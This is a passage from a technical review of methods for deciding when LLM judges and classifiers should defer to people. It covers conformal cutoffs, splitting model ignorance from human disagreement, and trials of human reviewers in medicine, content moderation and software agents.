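Models acting as judges often favour a reply because of its position. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this by asking the judge twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and averaging the two probabilities it gives for the same reply. If the judge gives reply A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which indicates low confidence. If it gives 0.9 both times, the average indicates high confidence. *SCOPE* then converts the average into an entropy, but with only two options this ranks items the same way as the average's distance from 0.5.

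The experiments covered four open models from 2024, each tested on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The method helped Qwen2.5-14B most. On MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations, its AUROC rose from 0.704 with ordinary likelihood to 0.777. The AUROC of the largest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rose only from 0.741 to 0.744.

With a 10% limit on errors, coverage on MT-Bench was 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and between 50% and 55% for the three larger judges. On Chatbot Arena, coverage ranged from 43.0% to 58.3%. On RewardBench, a collection of easier pairs, Qwen2.5-32B answered 98.3% of them. The average error rate over 1,000 random splits was always just below 10%.

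Badshah and colleagues choose the cutoff with a much looser rule than the binomial test. If the system accepts $n$ calibration items and gets $k$ of them wrong, a cutoff passes when

$$k \le \alpha n - 1$$

With 100 accepted items, a 10% limit allows nine errors, but the binomial test at 90% confidence allows only five. The system uses the lowest cutoff that passes, even if higher ones fail.

They present a proof that this rule keeps the average error rate among accepted judgements below the limit, but the proof wrongly treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items, when the cutoff was fitted to the calibration items alone. Suppose the confidence score is pure noise and the judge is wrong on 12% of all items. Every cutoff then has a true error rate of 12%. Yet in 28% of calibration sets, the judge will by luck be right on all ten of the highest-scoring items, which is enough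 for a cutoff to pass. The system will then be wrong on 12% of the new items it answers, above the 10% limit. Angelopoulos handles this problem, which arises with non-monotonic losses, by adding a correction for unstable cutoffs.

The gap caused no visible harm in the experiments, where the scores were informative and the calibration sets had 1,000 items. But when the average error rate is just below the limit, many individual runs still exceed it. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded 10%. Jung and colleagues count the runs that meet the target, and by that standard this cutoff is about as reliable as one chosen without a test.

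That weakens the paper's comparison with the earlier method. On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues report coverage of 50% to 54% for their three larger judges and 17% to 20% for the procedure of Jung and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the earlier procedure's stricter guarantee, and part comes from the confidence score, because Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of the five simulated annotators instead of averaging their probabilities. With five votes between two options, the majority's share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so the procedure could in effect accept only unanimous items.

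They also tried repeating one prompt, which is the closest test here to ordinary answer spread. With five samples at a temperature of 0.7, the share of matching verdicts had an AUROC of 0.5 or lower in five of six cases, which at face value is no better than chance at finding errors. But the majority verdict of Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench was right 84.3% of the time, versus 73.1% for its single most likely verdict. Repeating a prompt that asks for one letter should mostly reproduce the most likely letter, so voting can't easily explain an 11-point gain. The repeated runs may have differed in some other way, such as letting the model reason first, so the result needs confirmation.

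When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the coverage of Qwen2.5-32B on MT-Bench fell from 50.6% to 5.4%, although the true error rate stayed low. Even a perfect judge would disagree with a tenth of the labels after this change, so it would appear to have reached the 10% error limit. A developer who plans to set a strict limit should therefore budget for several labels per item.

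A cutoff chosen on one dataset did not always work on another. Cutoffs from RewardBench led to error rates of 14.9% to 20.3% on Chatbot Arena. Cutoffs from the harder datasets kept errors on RewardBench between 3.5% and 6.7%, but the judges declined pairs they could have answered.

### Training the confidence score

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to train the confidence score itself. The method starts with the same five people and five examples each, but prompts the judge with every non-empty subset of each person's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five people give up to 155 prompts. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one score.

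The network trains on pairs of items, one on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it didn't. It learns to score the first item higher by at least a certain margin. A large margin makes the network separate the items clearly but is hard to achieve when the labels are noisy, so the margin is adjusted during training. For Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, the AUROC was 0.610 with Simulated Annotators, 0.659 with a trained network and no margin, and 0.706 with the adaptive margin.

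Jin and colleagues then used fixed-sequence testing to choose cutoffs for an 85% target, again with 500 calibration items and 1,000 splits. Their judges were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. HH-RLHF contains replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Coverage, Simulated Annotators | Runs that met the target | Coverage, trained score | Runs that met the target |
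|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The trained score did better on every dataset, but by only a few points. It needed about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and up to 31 times as many prompts. With a different sequence of judges, which began with Mistral 7B, the trained score met the target in 42.8% to 82.1% of runs, below the promised 90% on all four datasets.

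Jin and colleagues connect these failures to scores that aren't monotonic, but fixed-sequence testing doesn't need monotonic scores. The results for answer likelihood on HH-RLHF are the hardest to explain. The system accepted 58.6% of the pairs on average and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. If the calibration and test items had come from the same random split and the procedure had worked as described, at most about one calibration set in ten should have produced a bad cutoff. Noise in the test set could add some misses, but not hundreds. A difference between the calibration and test data, or a departure from the procedure, is a more likely cause than a poor ranking. A developer who sees such a result should check for those two problems before training a better score.

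### Comparing the model with a held-out person

A fixed target for agreement with people, such as 85%, doesn't account for how well people agree with each other. It may be too low for spelling mistakes and impossible to reach for jokes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead proposes testing whether the model can stand in for one of the human annotators.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have labelled the same 100 comments. We hold out Ana's labels and measure how often she agrees with Ben and Chloe, then how often the model agrees with them. We repeat this for Ben and for Chloe. If Ana matches the other two 75% of the time and the model matches them 78%, replacing Ana with the model would not make the labels less consistent. The model doesn't have to reach 85%, because the people don't either. In experiments with six models and ten datasets, some models could replace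 annotators on some tasks, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open models.

The original test is meant for datasets in which the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require this. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the panels that include its label is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

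Both tests produce a single result for a model on a whole task, so neither sets a cutoff directly. A developer could adapt them by testing only the items above a high cutoff, then lowering the cutoff step by step until the model fails. Several people would have to label every item, and there would have to be enough items above the highest cutoff to run the test. If a fifth of the items are above it, testing on 100 of them would require labelling 500.

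A cutoff chosen this way would hold the model to a lower standard on contested items. In the data from Jung and colleagues, people agreed less on the declined pairs than on the accepted ones, so the model might meet the standard on declined pairs where it could never reach 90% agreement. That is reasonable if the alternative is a single reviewer, who would match the other people no more often than the model does. It is less reasonable if the developer can convene a panel, or if a wrong decision would have serious consequences. When people agree with each other barely more often than chance, a model can meet the standard by matching them no more often than that.

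## Simulations and label data: separating a model's ignorance from human disagreement

The experiments with judges counted a judgement as right if it matched a human preference, often the majority's. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) objects to measuring confidence against the majority label when people are split. Suppose 60% of readers find each comment in a test set insulting, and a model predicts exactly that split. Its top label, "insulting", matches the majority every time, so its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 100%. This counts as a calibration error of 40 percentage points, although the model predicted the split exactly. Removing that error would mean training the model to report 100% for comments that 40% of readers don't find insulting.

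Baan and colleagues used part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, to score a hypothetical classifier that reports the exact share of annotators who chose each label. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a model from 2019. They then divided RoBERTa's logits by a constant to make its predictions less extreme, which cut its calibration error to 0.03. But the average gap between its distribution and the human one fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The change reduced the number of predictions that were very far from the human distribution, but also the number that nearly matched it.

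The objection is to using the majority label, not to calibration itself. If we graded each answer against one randomly chosen reader, the model in the example would be right 60% of the time and perfectly calibrated. The majority label is still a sensible standard for an organisation that has decided to follow the majority. That organisation needs to know how likely the model's label is to match the majority's, which differs from the share of people who would choose that label.

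### Predicting the whole distribution

The alternative is to have the model predict the share of people who would choose each label, then compare its prediction with the actual shares for each item. Baan and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the two distributions, the difference in their entropy, and whether they rank the labels in the same order. If people split 60–40 and a model predicts 40–60, the entropies are equal, but the order is wrong and the gap is 20 points.

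Even a good prediction will differ somewhat from the votes. To see how much error to expect, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated them as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors were much larger than the errors from these samples.

They also acknowledge that a single distribution per item is a simplification. If one community finds a comment insulting and another doesn't, a 50–50 prediction is accurate for the two combined but not for either one.

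### Two items with the same entropy

A predicted distribution doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a system predicts a 50–50 split for each of two comments. It has no evidence about how people see the first, but has evidence equivalent to 100 evenly divided votes on the second. Simulated Annotators, which averages predictions for several people into one confidence score, could give both comments the same score.

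We can describe the system's knowledge with a probability distribution over the unknown share $p$ of people who would say "insulting". A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters act roughly like counts of votes for and against. Beta(1,1) makes every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Beta(50,50) gives about a 95% probability that the share is between 40% and 60%.

The entropy of the prediction then splits into two parts:

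$$H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)$$

Here $m$ is the average of $p$, and $y$ is the next person's label. The first part, $E[H(p)]$, is the expected human disagreement, which is aleatoric. The second, $I(y;p)$, is the system's uncertainty about how people would label the item, which is epistemic. It measures how much one more label would reduce uncertainty about $p$ on average.

For a belief of the form Beta(a,a), where a is a whole number, the expected disagreement is a short sum:

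$$E[H(p)] = \frac{1}{a+1} + \frac{1}{a+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{2a}$$

For Beta(1,1) the sum is 1/2. For Beta(50,50) it runs from 1/51 to 1/100 and equals 0.688. The total entropy of a 50–50 prediction is 0.693 nats in both cases, which leaves 0.193 nats of ignorance for the unknown comment and about 0.005 for the well-studied one. If the next reader says "insulting", the estimate rises from 50% to 67% for the unknown comment and to 50.5% for the well-studied one.

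Ten sampled answers that split 5–5 also have an entropy of 0.693, whichever belief is justified. Drawing a thousand samples would measure the model's own distribution more precisely, but it wouldn't show how far that distribution is from the human one. Measuring that distance requires comparing the model's predictions with human labels.

### Dice as a crowd with known opinions

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, builds such a comparison. A judge model predicts how people's labels will be distributed, and the program counts that prediction as a number of imaginary votes, which Lail calls trust. It then adds the real labels:

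$$\alpha = \lambda \hat{q} + c$$

In this formula, $\hat{q}$ is the judge's prediction, $\lambda$ is the trust and $c$ holds the counts of real labels. Suppose the judge predicts 70%, 20% and 10% for three labels, and the trust is 5. The prediction then counts as 3.5, 1 and 0.5 votes. If three people choose the second label, the totals become 3.5, 4 and 0.5, and the estimate changes to 44%, 50% and 6%. The totals are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. The entropy split can be calculated from these parameters with a formula.

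A regression estimates how much to trust each prediction. It uses existing human labels and signals such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its answers vary with the wording of the prompt, and the item's similarity to labelled items.

A real crowd's opinions are never known exactly, so Lail first replaced the people with 500 three-sided dice of known bias. Each roll stood for one person's label. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The descriptions gave one of four levels of information about the bias: none, a weak hint, its direction, or strong information. The program also received between zero and ten real rolls per die.

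Each estimate correlated mainly with the quantity it was meant to measure. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true entropy of the die (95% interval 0.32 to 0.55) and −0.12 with the error in the predicted shares. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with that error (0.51 to 0.70) and 0.08 with the true entropy. As the program received more rolls, average ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

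The judge's own signals were much less useful. In the table, error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true shares, and can range from 0 to 2. Variation is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities across three wordings of the prompt.

| Information in the description | Stated confidence (0–100) | Judge's error | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 90.9 | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
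| Weak hint | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.0008 |
| Direction of the bias | 59.1 | 0.41 | 0.0018 |
| Strong information | 14.8 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

With no information, the judge was very confident, perhaps because it assumed the die was fair. Its confidence fell sharply when it was told only that the die was weighted, and was still low when its predictions were almost exact. Lail describes the confidence as calibrated when information is nearly complete, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. Variation between prompts was smallest when the judge had no information. The judge predicted distributions rather than sampling answers, so the result doesn't test answer spread directly, but it resembles the repeated errors that answer spread misses.

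Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Lail gave the regression each die's description type, a direct clue to how much the judge knew. A deployed system would have to infer this. Total entropy alone also correlated with the error at 0.57, not far below 0.66, because this judge predicted equal shares when it was ignorant. Lail found no reliable difference between ranking by ignorance and ranking by entropy when choosing which dice to roll more.

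### Spending a labelling budget on ChaosNLI

Lail then used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. For each item, he set aside half of the 100 human labels to measure error. The program started with zero to ten labels from the other half, then drew more from that half for the tenth of the items that a rule ranked highest. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the total error on those 311 items, in the same units as for the dice.

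| Rule for choosing items | Error removed | Difference from entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 | +6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 | +6.1 (−0.0 to 12.4) |
| Highest estimated value of one more label | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Random | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | – |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |

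Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But Lail's planned main comparison used the estimated value of one more label, and that result was inconclusive. The result for ignorance is exploratory and comes from a comparison of several rules, so its interval is weaker evidence than if ignorance had been the only rule tested. With a budget of 20% of the items, the advantage grew to 12.8 units (4.3 to 20.4). At budgets below 10%, the results were inconclusive.

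Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking them by ignorance, which removed only 0.7 units more (interval −6.3 to 7.1). The regression had learned nearly the same trust for every item, equivalent to about five labels, so the items differed mainly in how many real labels the program had already received.

The ChaosNLI experiment supports a way to allocate a labelling budget on partly labelled data, but not a better way to choose which new questions to defer. A new question to a deployed system normally has no human labels, so every question starts with the same label count. If trust is also the same for every question, ranking by ignorance gives almost the same order as ranking by entropy.

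The method could help with new questions if trust varied and the regression could detect the variation. In one of Lail's simulations, the judge's accuracy varied from item to item but its stated confidence carried no information, and the method's advantage over entropy fell to 3.6 percentage points of the best possible gain. Adding a moderately good signal of how familiar each item was to the judge, obtained without asking the judge, raised the advantage to 23.5 points. Lail says that no public dataset has both enough labels per item and items that differ clearly in how familiar they are to the judge.

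All the experiments used one judge model and one prompt design. The intervals come from redrawing the labels for a fixed set of items, so they don't cover the variation that new items would add. According to McKay, in *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*, Lail works for Composo, a London company that sells software for evaluating language-model applications. The company has a commercial interest in better evaluation methods, although the paper reports the tie and the inconclusive main comparison.

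### What deferral is for

Whether a system should defer a divisive or unfamiliar item depends on why the developer wants a person to handle it. The person might prevent an error, provide information that improves later estimates, or make a choice that a machine shouldn't make. These purposes require cutoffs on different quantities.

The invented example below applies one cutoff for each purpose to four comments. The "expected share" column gives the system's estimate of the share of readers who would say "insulting".

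| Comment | Belief | Expected share | Ignorance (nats) | Defer to avoid error? | Defer to gain information? | Defer because contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(1,1) | 50% | 0.193 | yes | yes | no |
| B | Beta(50,50) | 50% | 0.005 | no | no | yes |
| C | Beta(4,1) | 80% | 0.084 | no | yes | no |
| D | Beta(80,20) | 80% | 0.005 | no | no | no |

Suppose a label that differs from the majority's costs 10 euros, and having one randomly chosen reader review a comment costs 1 euro. For comment A, the system has a 50% chance of matching the majority and the reader has a 75% chance, so answering costs 5 euros on average and deferring costs 3.50. For comment B, the reader has only about a 54% chance, so deferring costs 5.60 euros on average and answering costs 5. The system should therefore answer B, even though it has only a 50% chance of matching the majority. The chance of matching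 the majority can also differ from the expected share of readers who would choose a label. For comment C, the system estimates that 80% of readers on average would choose "insulting", but that there is a 94% chance that a majority would.

A developer who defers comments to gain information needs a cutoff on ignorance, here 0.05 nats. The cutoff should depend on the price of a label and on how often the system will use what it learns. By Lail's formula for the value of one more label, a label for A reduces expected squared error about 1,100 times as much as a label for B. This reason for deferring does not apply if a comment will never come up again and its label would not help with other comments.

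For contested choices, suppose a policy requires people to decide any comment on which at least 30% of readers would disagree with the majority. The system defers if that much disagreement is more likely than not. The probability is 40% for A, over 99% for B, 23% for C and about 1% for D, so the system defers only on B. B is one of the two comments on which the system would learn least from another label.

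The right decision can also change as labels arrive. If ten people label comment A and split 5–5, the belief becomes Beta(6,6). Ignorance falls to 0.040 nats, which is no longer enough to justify collecting more labels. But the probability that the comment is contested rises from 40% to 84%, so the policy now requires people to decide it.

Gillespie argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020) that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) quotes his suggestion that software should handle most cases and leave the controversial ones to human reviewers. Gillespie's reason is that a society has to keep reconsidering its values, which is a reason to involve people even if a model could predict their votes perfectly.

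However, a system doesn't always need to defer when people disagree. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, argue that it can answer a clear but ambiguous case with a mixed prediction. If half of viewers see the expression in a video as fear and half as surprise, the system can report both. This works when the user wants a description, but when a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, someone still has to decide.

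### Cutoffs fitted to human disagreement

A rule for contested choices needs a prediction of how much people will disagree about a new item. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much people disagree about it, using comments with at least ten human labels each. If a share $a$ of people call a comment toxic, they define disagreement as

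$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

The disagreement score is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The researchers preferred it to entropy because entropy barely differs between fairly even splits. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, almost the maximum of 1, but a disagreement score of 0.8.

The moderator chooses the level of disagreement at which a person should review a comment. A conformal method then puts an interval around the predicted disagreement, and the system defers if the upper end of the interval is above the chosen level. It also defers if the classifier can't rule out either label. A classifier trained only to detect toxicity could find at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments from its own uncertainty, which supports predicting disagreement separately. But these predictions were rough, with an average error of about 0.17, equivalent to being wrong by eight percentage points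 about the share of people who call a comment toxic.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the cutoff on the distance between the classifier's distribution and an estimate of the human one. On 312 ChaosNLI items, the classifier could answer 8.5% at 90% accuracy when the score was its highest probability, and 35.6% when the score was the distance plus the classifier's entropy. On hate speech from the main test set, the method did about as well as the highest probability, with an AUROC of 0.779 against 0.781.

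Distance alone would let the system answer whenever it correctly predicts an even split. Adding entropy makes it defer those items too, so the system can defer for two reasons, and a developer can't tell from the combined score which one applies. The main comparisons also omit an obvious alternative, answering with the most likely label under the estimated human distribution.

Training a system to estimate its own ignorance is harder than training it to predict how people's votes will split. Wang and colleagues point out that a common training loss compares only the predicted and actual vote shares. If ten people split 1–2–7, a prediction with those shares has zero loss whether it represents evidence worth ten votes or a hundred. They therefore use a loss based on the vote counts, which can differ between the two predictions. Even so, in their simulation the rank correlation between estimated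 and true strength of evidence was 0.20 with five votes per item and 0.41 with twenty.

These systems are all trained classifiers, and there is less evidence on using a language model's own uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared the concentration of three models' label probabilities with human agreement. On news sentences labelled for bias, agreement rose with concentration for two of the models but not consistently for the third. On hate speech, people agreed most on the items where each model's probabilities were most concentrated, but agreement showed no steady pattern across the other items. A developer could use concentration to pick out the clearest items, but a cutoff in the middle of the range might not separate contested items from settled ones.

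No published study appears to fit a cutoff on the entropy of repeated samples directly to the entropy of human labels. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated their comparison across models using entropy, they again found more disagreement on texts that split the human coders, but they compared averages and set no cutoff. The closest match is *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation whose baselines include agreement among ten sampled answers and semantic entropy over ten samples. The researchers treated the quarter of calibration items with the most varied human ratings as contested, measuring variation by standard deviation rather than entropy. For each score, they chose the cutoff that flagged contested items with the highest F1, which balances the share of flagged items that are contested against the share of contested items that are flagged.

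Defining contested items as the top quarter means that a quarter of the items count as contested even in a dataset where people mostly agree. A cutoff chosen this way may not suit a platform with more or fewer disputes. F1 also doesn't account for the cost of sending an item to people or the harm of deciding it by machine.

A developer could avoid both problems by fixing the level of human disagreement in advance and testing how many contested items a cutoff misses. If 100 labelled items are contested and the cutoff misses five, the exact binomial bound puts the true miss rate below about 9.1% at 90% confidence. The labels would be expensive. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 12 to 15 per item. If a quarter of the items are contested, finding 100 would take about 400 items and 4,800 to 6,000 labels.

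Such a cutoff would still send people some items on which the model is merely ignorant. People would mostly agree on these items, so the first few labels would often be enough to identify them. The developer would then need a panel only for the items on which people disagreed.

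## Trials in clinics, content moderation and software agents

A cutoff controls only the errors in the answers that the system gives itself. The people who receive the remaining questions also make mistakes. If $c$ is the coverage, the error rate of the whole system is

$$\text{total error} = c \cdot r_{\text{model}} + (1-c) \cdot r_{\text{reviewer}}$$

where $r_{\text{model}}$ is the selective risk and $r_{\text{reviewer}}$ is the reviewers' error rate on the deferred questions. Suppose the system answers 80% of the questions and gets 3% of those wrong. If reviewers err on 5% of the deferred questions, the total error is 3.4%. If they err on 20%, it is 6.4%, and most of the errors are theirs.

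If the model would have got 25% of the deferred questions wrong, answering everything would give a total error of 7.4%. Reviewers who get 20% of them wrong lower the total error by just one percentage point, and reviewers who get 30% wrong raise it. A developer has to measure the reviewers' error rate on deferred questions, because these are usually harder than the rest. The rate may also depend on what reviewers see on screen and how many questions they handle in a day.

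Few studies measure how often human reviewers get deferred cases wrong. Many apply a deferral rule to data that people labelled earlier and count the existing label as the reviewer's answer, which assumes that reviewers make no errors.

### Uncertain cases in spinal scan reports

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, gave deferred cases to people. Their system reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and predicts whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the lower spine. When it is uncertain, it defers the case with a short text that gives the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, and a probability. In one example, the report describes a narrowed opening that compresses a nerve root but never names the condition, and the model puts the probability at 60%.

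The system can defer based on the model's stated probability, the output of a probe on the model's internal states, or the average of the two. It doesn't use disagreement among sampled answers. It sends the predictions closest to 50% to a person first. The model is a 13-billion-parameter derivative of Llama 2, so its accuracy is of historical interest.

Strong and colleagues used 540 test cases to measure the accuracy of predictions that were not deferred, averaged over all possible deferral rates. It was 0.987 with the stated probability and 0.997 with the probe. About 95% of the labels are negative, so a program that always answered "absent" would score about 0.95. Before fine-tuning, the stated probability scored 0.897.

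In the pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 most uncertain predictions. Each participant first read the report and gave an answer. Participants who agreed with the model moved on to the next case, while those who disagreed saw the guidance and could change their answers. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply following it.

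None of the participants specialised in spinal disorders, so the pilot doesn't show how much the guidance would help a radiologist. The guidance also couldn't correct errors that a participant shared with the model, because participants saw it only when they disagreed with the model. Part of the improvement may have come from participants taking a second look after learning that the model disagreed. A control group told only about the disagreement would have separated this effect from that of the guidance.

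The order of the steps probably matters too, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's reasons. This protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A clinic that displayed the guidance next to the report would lose that protection.

The 30 cases are 5.6% of the test set. By the formula above, reducing the reviewers' error rate on them by ten percentage points would lower the total error by about 0.6 points. But if about 5% of the test cases are positive, there are only about 27 positive cases, so correcting even a few diagnoses could matter.

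### Showing reviewers the conflicting answers

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see how the model's answers differed. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023) tested a version of this idea with Codex, an early OpenAI model now long outdated. The researchers wrote four prompts, each suited to a different kind of question, such as factual or mathematical. A classifier chose among the four answers using the model's confidence, features of the question and the agreement between the answers. Including agreement raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 26.6% to 45.9%. The classifier therefore relied partly on how much the answers differed, although the differences came from the prompts rather than from repeated sampling.

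Twenty people recruited online each judged whether 20 of the system's answers were right. Ten saw only the question and the final answer, while the other ten also saw all four answers with their scores.

| | Final answer only | All four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 75.0% | 89.4% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 36.8% | 43.8% |
| Average confidence when correct | 0.69 | 0.78 |
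| Average confidence when mistaken | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Minutes for 20 questions | 15.0 | 13.2 |

The extra information made people more accurate without slowing them down, but they still accepted 56% of the wrong answers and were more confident in their mistakes. The rates in the table imply that 37% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 43% in the group that saw only the final answer.

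One question asked which of two documentaries was filmed first. Three of the four prompts led to the wrong film, and the score was low enough that the system would have abstained. A participant trusted the answer anyway, explaining that all but one of the versions agreed. Reviewers who see conflicting answers can easily treat them as votes and trust the majority.

The participants judged a random sample of answers, about half of which were right. Deferred answers are wrong more often. If 70% of them were wrong and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the study, those who saw all four answers would judge 57% correctly, compared with 70% for someone who rejected every answer without reading it. A real reviewer could also look up the right answer, which might help far more than seeing the model's alternatives.

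With ten people in each group, a few unusually careful participants could account for some of the difference. A session of 20 questions is also too short to show whether accuracy would hold up under a heavy workload. At the faster group's speed of 40 seconds per question, 1,000 deferred questions would take 11 hours.

### Content moderation on existing labels

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is right. The language model answers with one digit, which stands for no, yes, inconclusive evidence or an inconclusive definition. The classifier's inputs include the probability and entropy of that digit, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose one of the inconclusive options. The researchers avoided repeated sampling because it is expensive at the scale of a large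 platform. They report that the classifier gives better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty scores, with models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families.

The inconclusive options could help a platform send each case to the right person. A senior reviewer can look at a video that lacks a transcript, but if the policy doesn't cover the case, someone has to amend it. Bachar and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The labels fit poorly, because finding the transcript could resolve the first kind, while more facts about the video may not settle what the policy should be.

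They choose the cutoff by cost, with a review costing 64% as much as an undetected error. They estimate the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers a business would expect to lose. But their formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it removes the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again. If an error costs 1 euro, sending a wrong decision to a reviewer saves 36 cents, but the formula counts a saving of 1.36 euros. With a calibrated score, Chow's rule would put the cutoff at 0.36, and their formula would put it at 0.68. The cutoffs they found were near 0.5, so the system probably defers more than these costs justify.

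At those prices, reviewing answers to yes-or-no questions may not save money. A review costs 64 cents, while an automatic decision need never cost more than 50 cents on average, because the system can give the opposite answer whenever the model's answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

The cost formula also assumes that moderators catch every error the system sends them. No moderator reviewed the deferred posts in this test, so it measures how well the classifier finds the language model's errors, but not how many of those errors moderators would catch.

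*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) states a similar assumption openly. Its cost model charges a flat fee for each deferred comment and treats the human decision as final, partly because a contested comment may have no true label. The system decides the other comments itself, using a cutoff that depends on the costs of the two possible errors:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{\text{fp}}}{C_{\text{fn}} + C_{\text{fp}}}$$

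Suppose removing a harmless comment costs 1 euro and leaving a harmful one up costs 4 euros. The system should then remove any comment with more than a 20% probability of harm. Removing a comment with a 50% probability of harm costs 50 cents on average, while a comment with a 20% probability costs 80 cents on average whether the system removes it or leaves it up. The second comment is therefore the better one to review, but a deferral rule based only on how close the probability is to 50% would choose the first.

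*Knowing When to Escalate* gave GPT-5.4 Nano five roles, such as a moderator focused on harm and one focused on free expression, and asked each for a decision and its reasons. The method measures whether the decisions agree and how similar the reasons are. The researchers were particularly interested in comments for which the roles gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, because these might reflect a conflict of values rather than a misunderstanding.

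On 1,000 comments, the method identified those with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy over ten samples and 0.64 for agreement among ten samples. The entropy of the five roles' decisions scored only 0.66, so most of the advantage came from comparing their reasons. This was also a replay on existing labels, so it did not test whether moderators would handle the disputed comments well.

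### Public comments on a regulation

US government agencies must read and answer public comments on the rules they propose, and some now use language models to sort the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what shops that accept food benefits must stock. On a sample of 150, the models averaged 93% to 96% accuracy in identifying whether the writer supported the rule. They differed much more when they named each comment's main argument. Mistral Medium used 137 different themes on average and GPT-5.4 used 237, though some of these may be different names for the same theme.

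Najera and colleagues propose using disagreement between different models, rather than among one model's samples, to decide which comments a person should read. They found that having the models choose from 17 categories written by experts suppressed the deeper disagreements, and they argue that it did so without resolving them. A developer who defers comments when models disagree should therefore expect the number deferred to depend on the list of categories, even if the comments are equally hard to interpret.

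One human annotator then labelled 40 comments selected to show different kinds of disagreement between the models. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator could keep the first label, adopt one from a model or write a new one. The revisions often introduced ideas that none of the models had suggested, which is some evidence that a reviewer can do more than pick the best model answer. But there was only one annotator, who might have had the same ideas on rereading the comments without the models' labels, and there was no answer key to show whether the revisions were improvements.

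### Software agents that should ask first

A language model that acts as a software agent can send emails, delete files or buy things. It defers to a person when it asks the user for permission before a doubtful action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied this with 156 invented scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may require permission.

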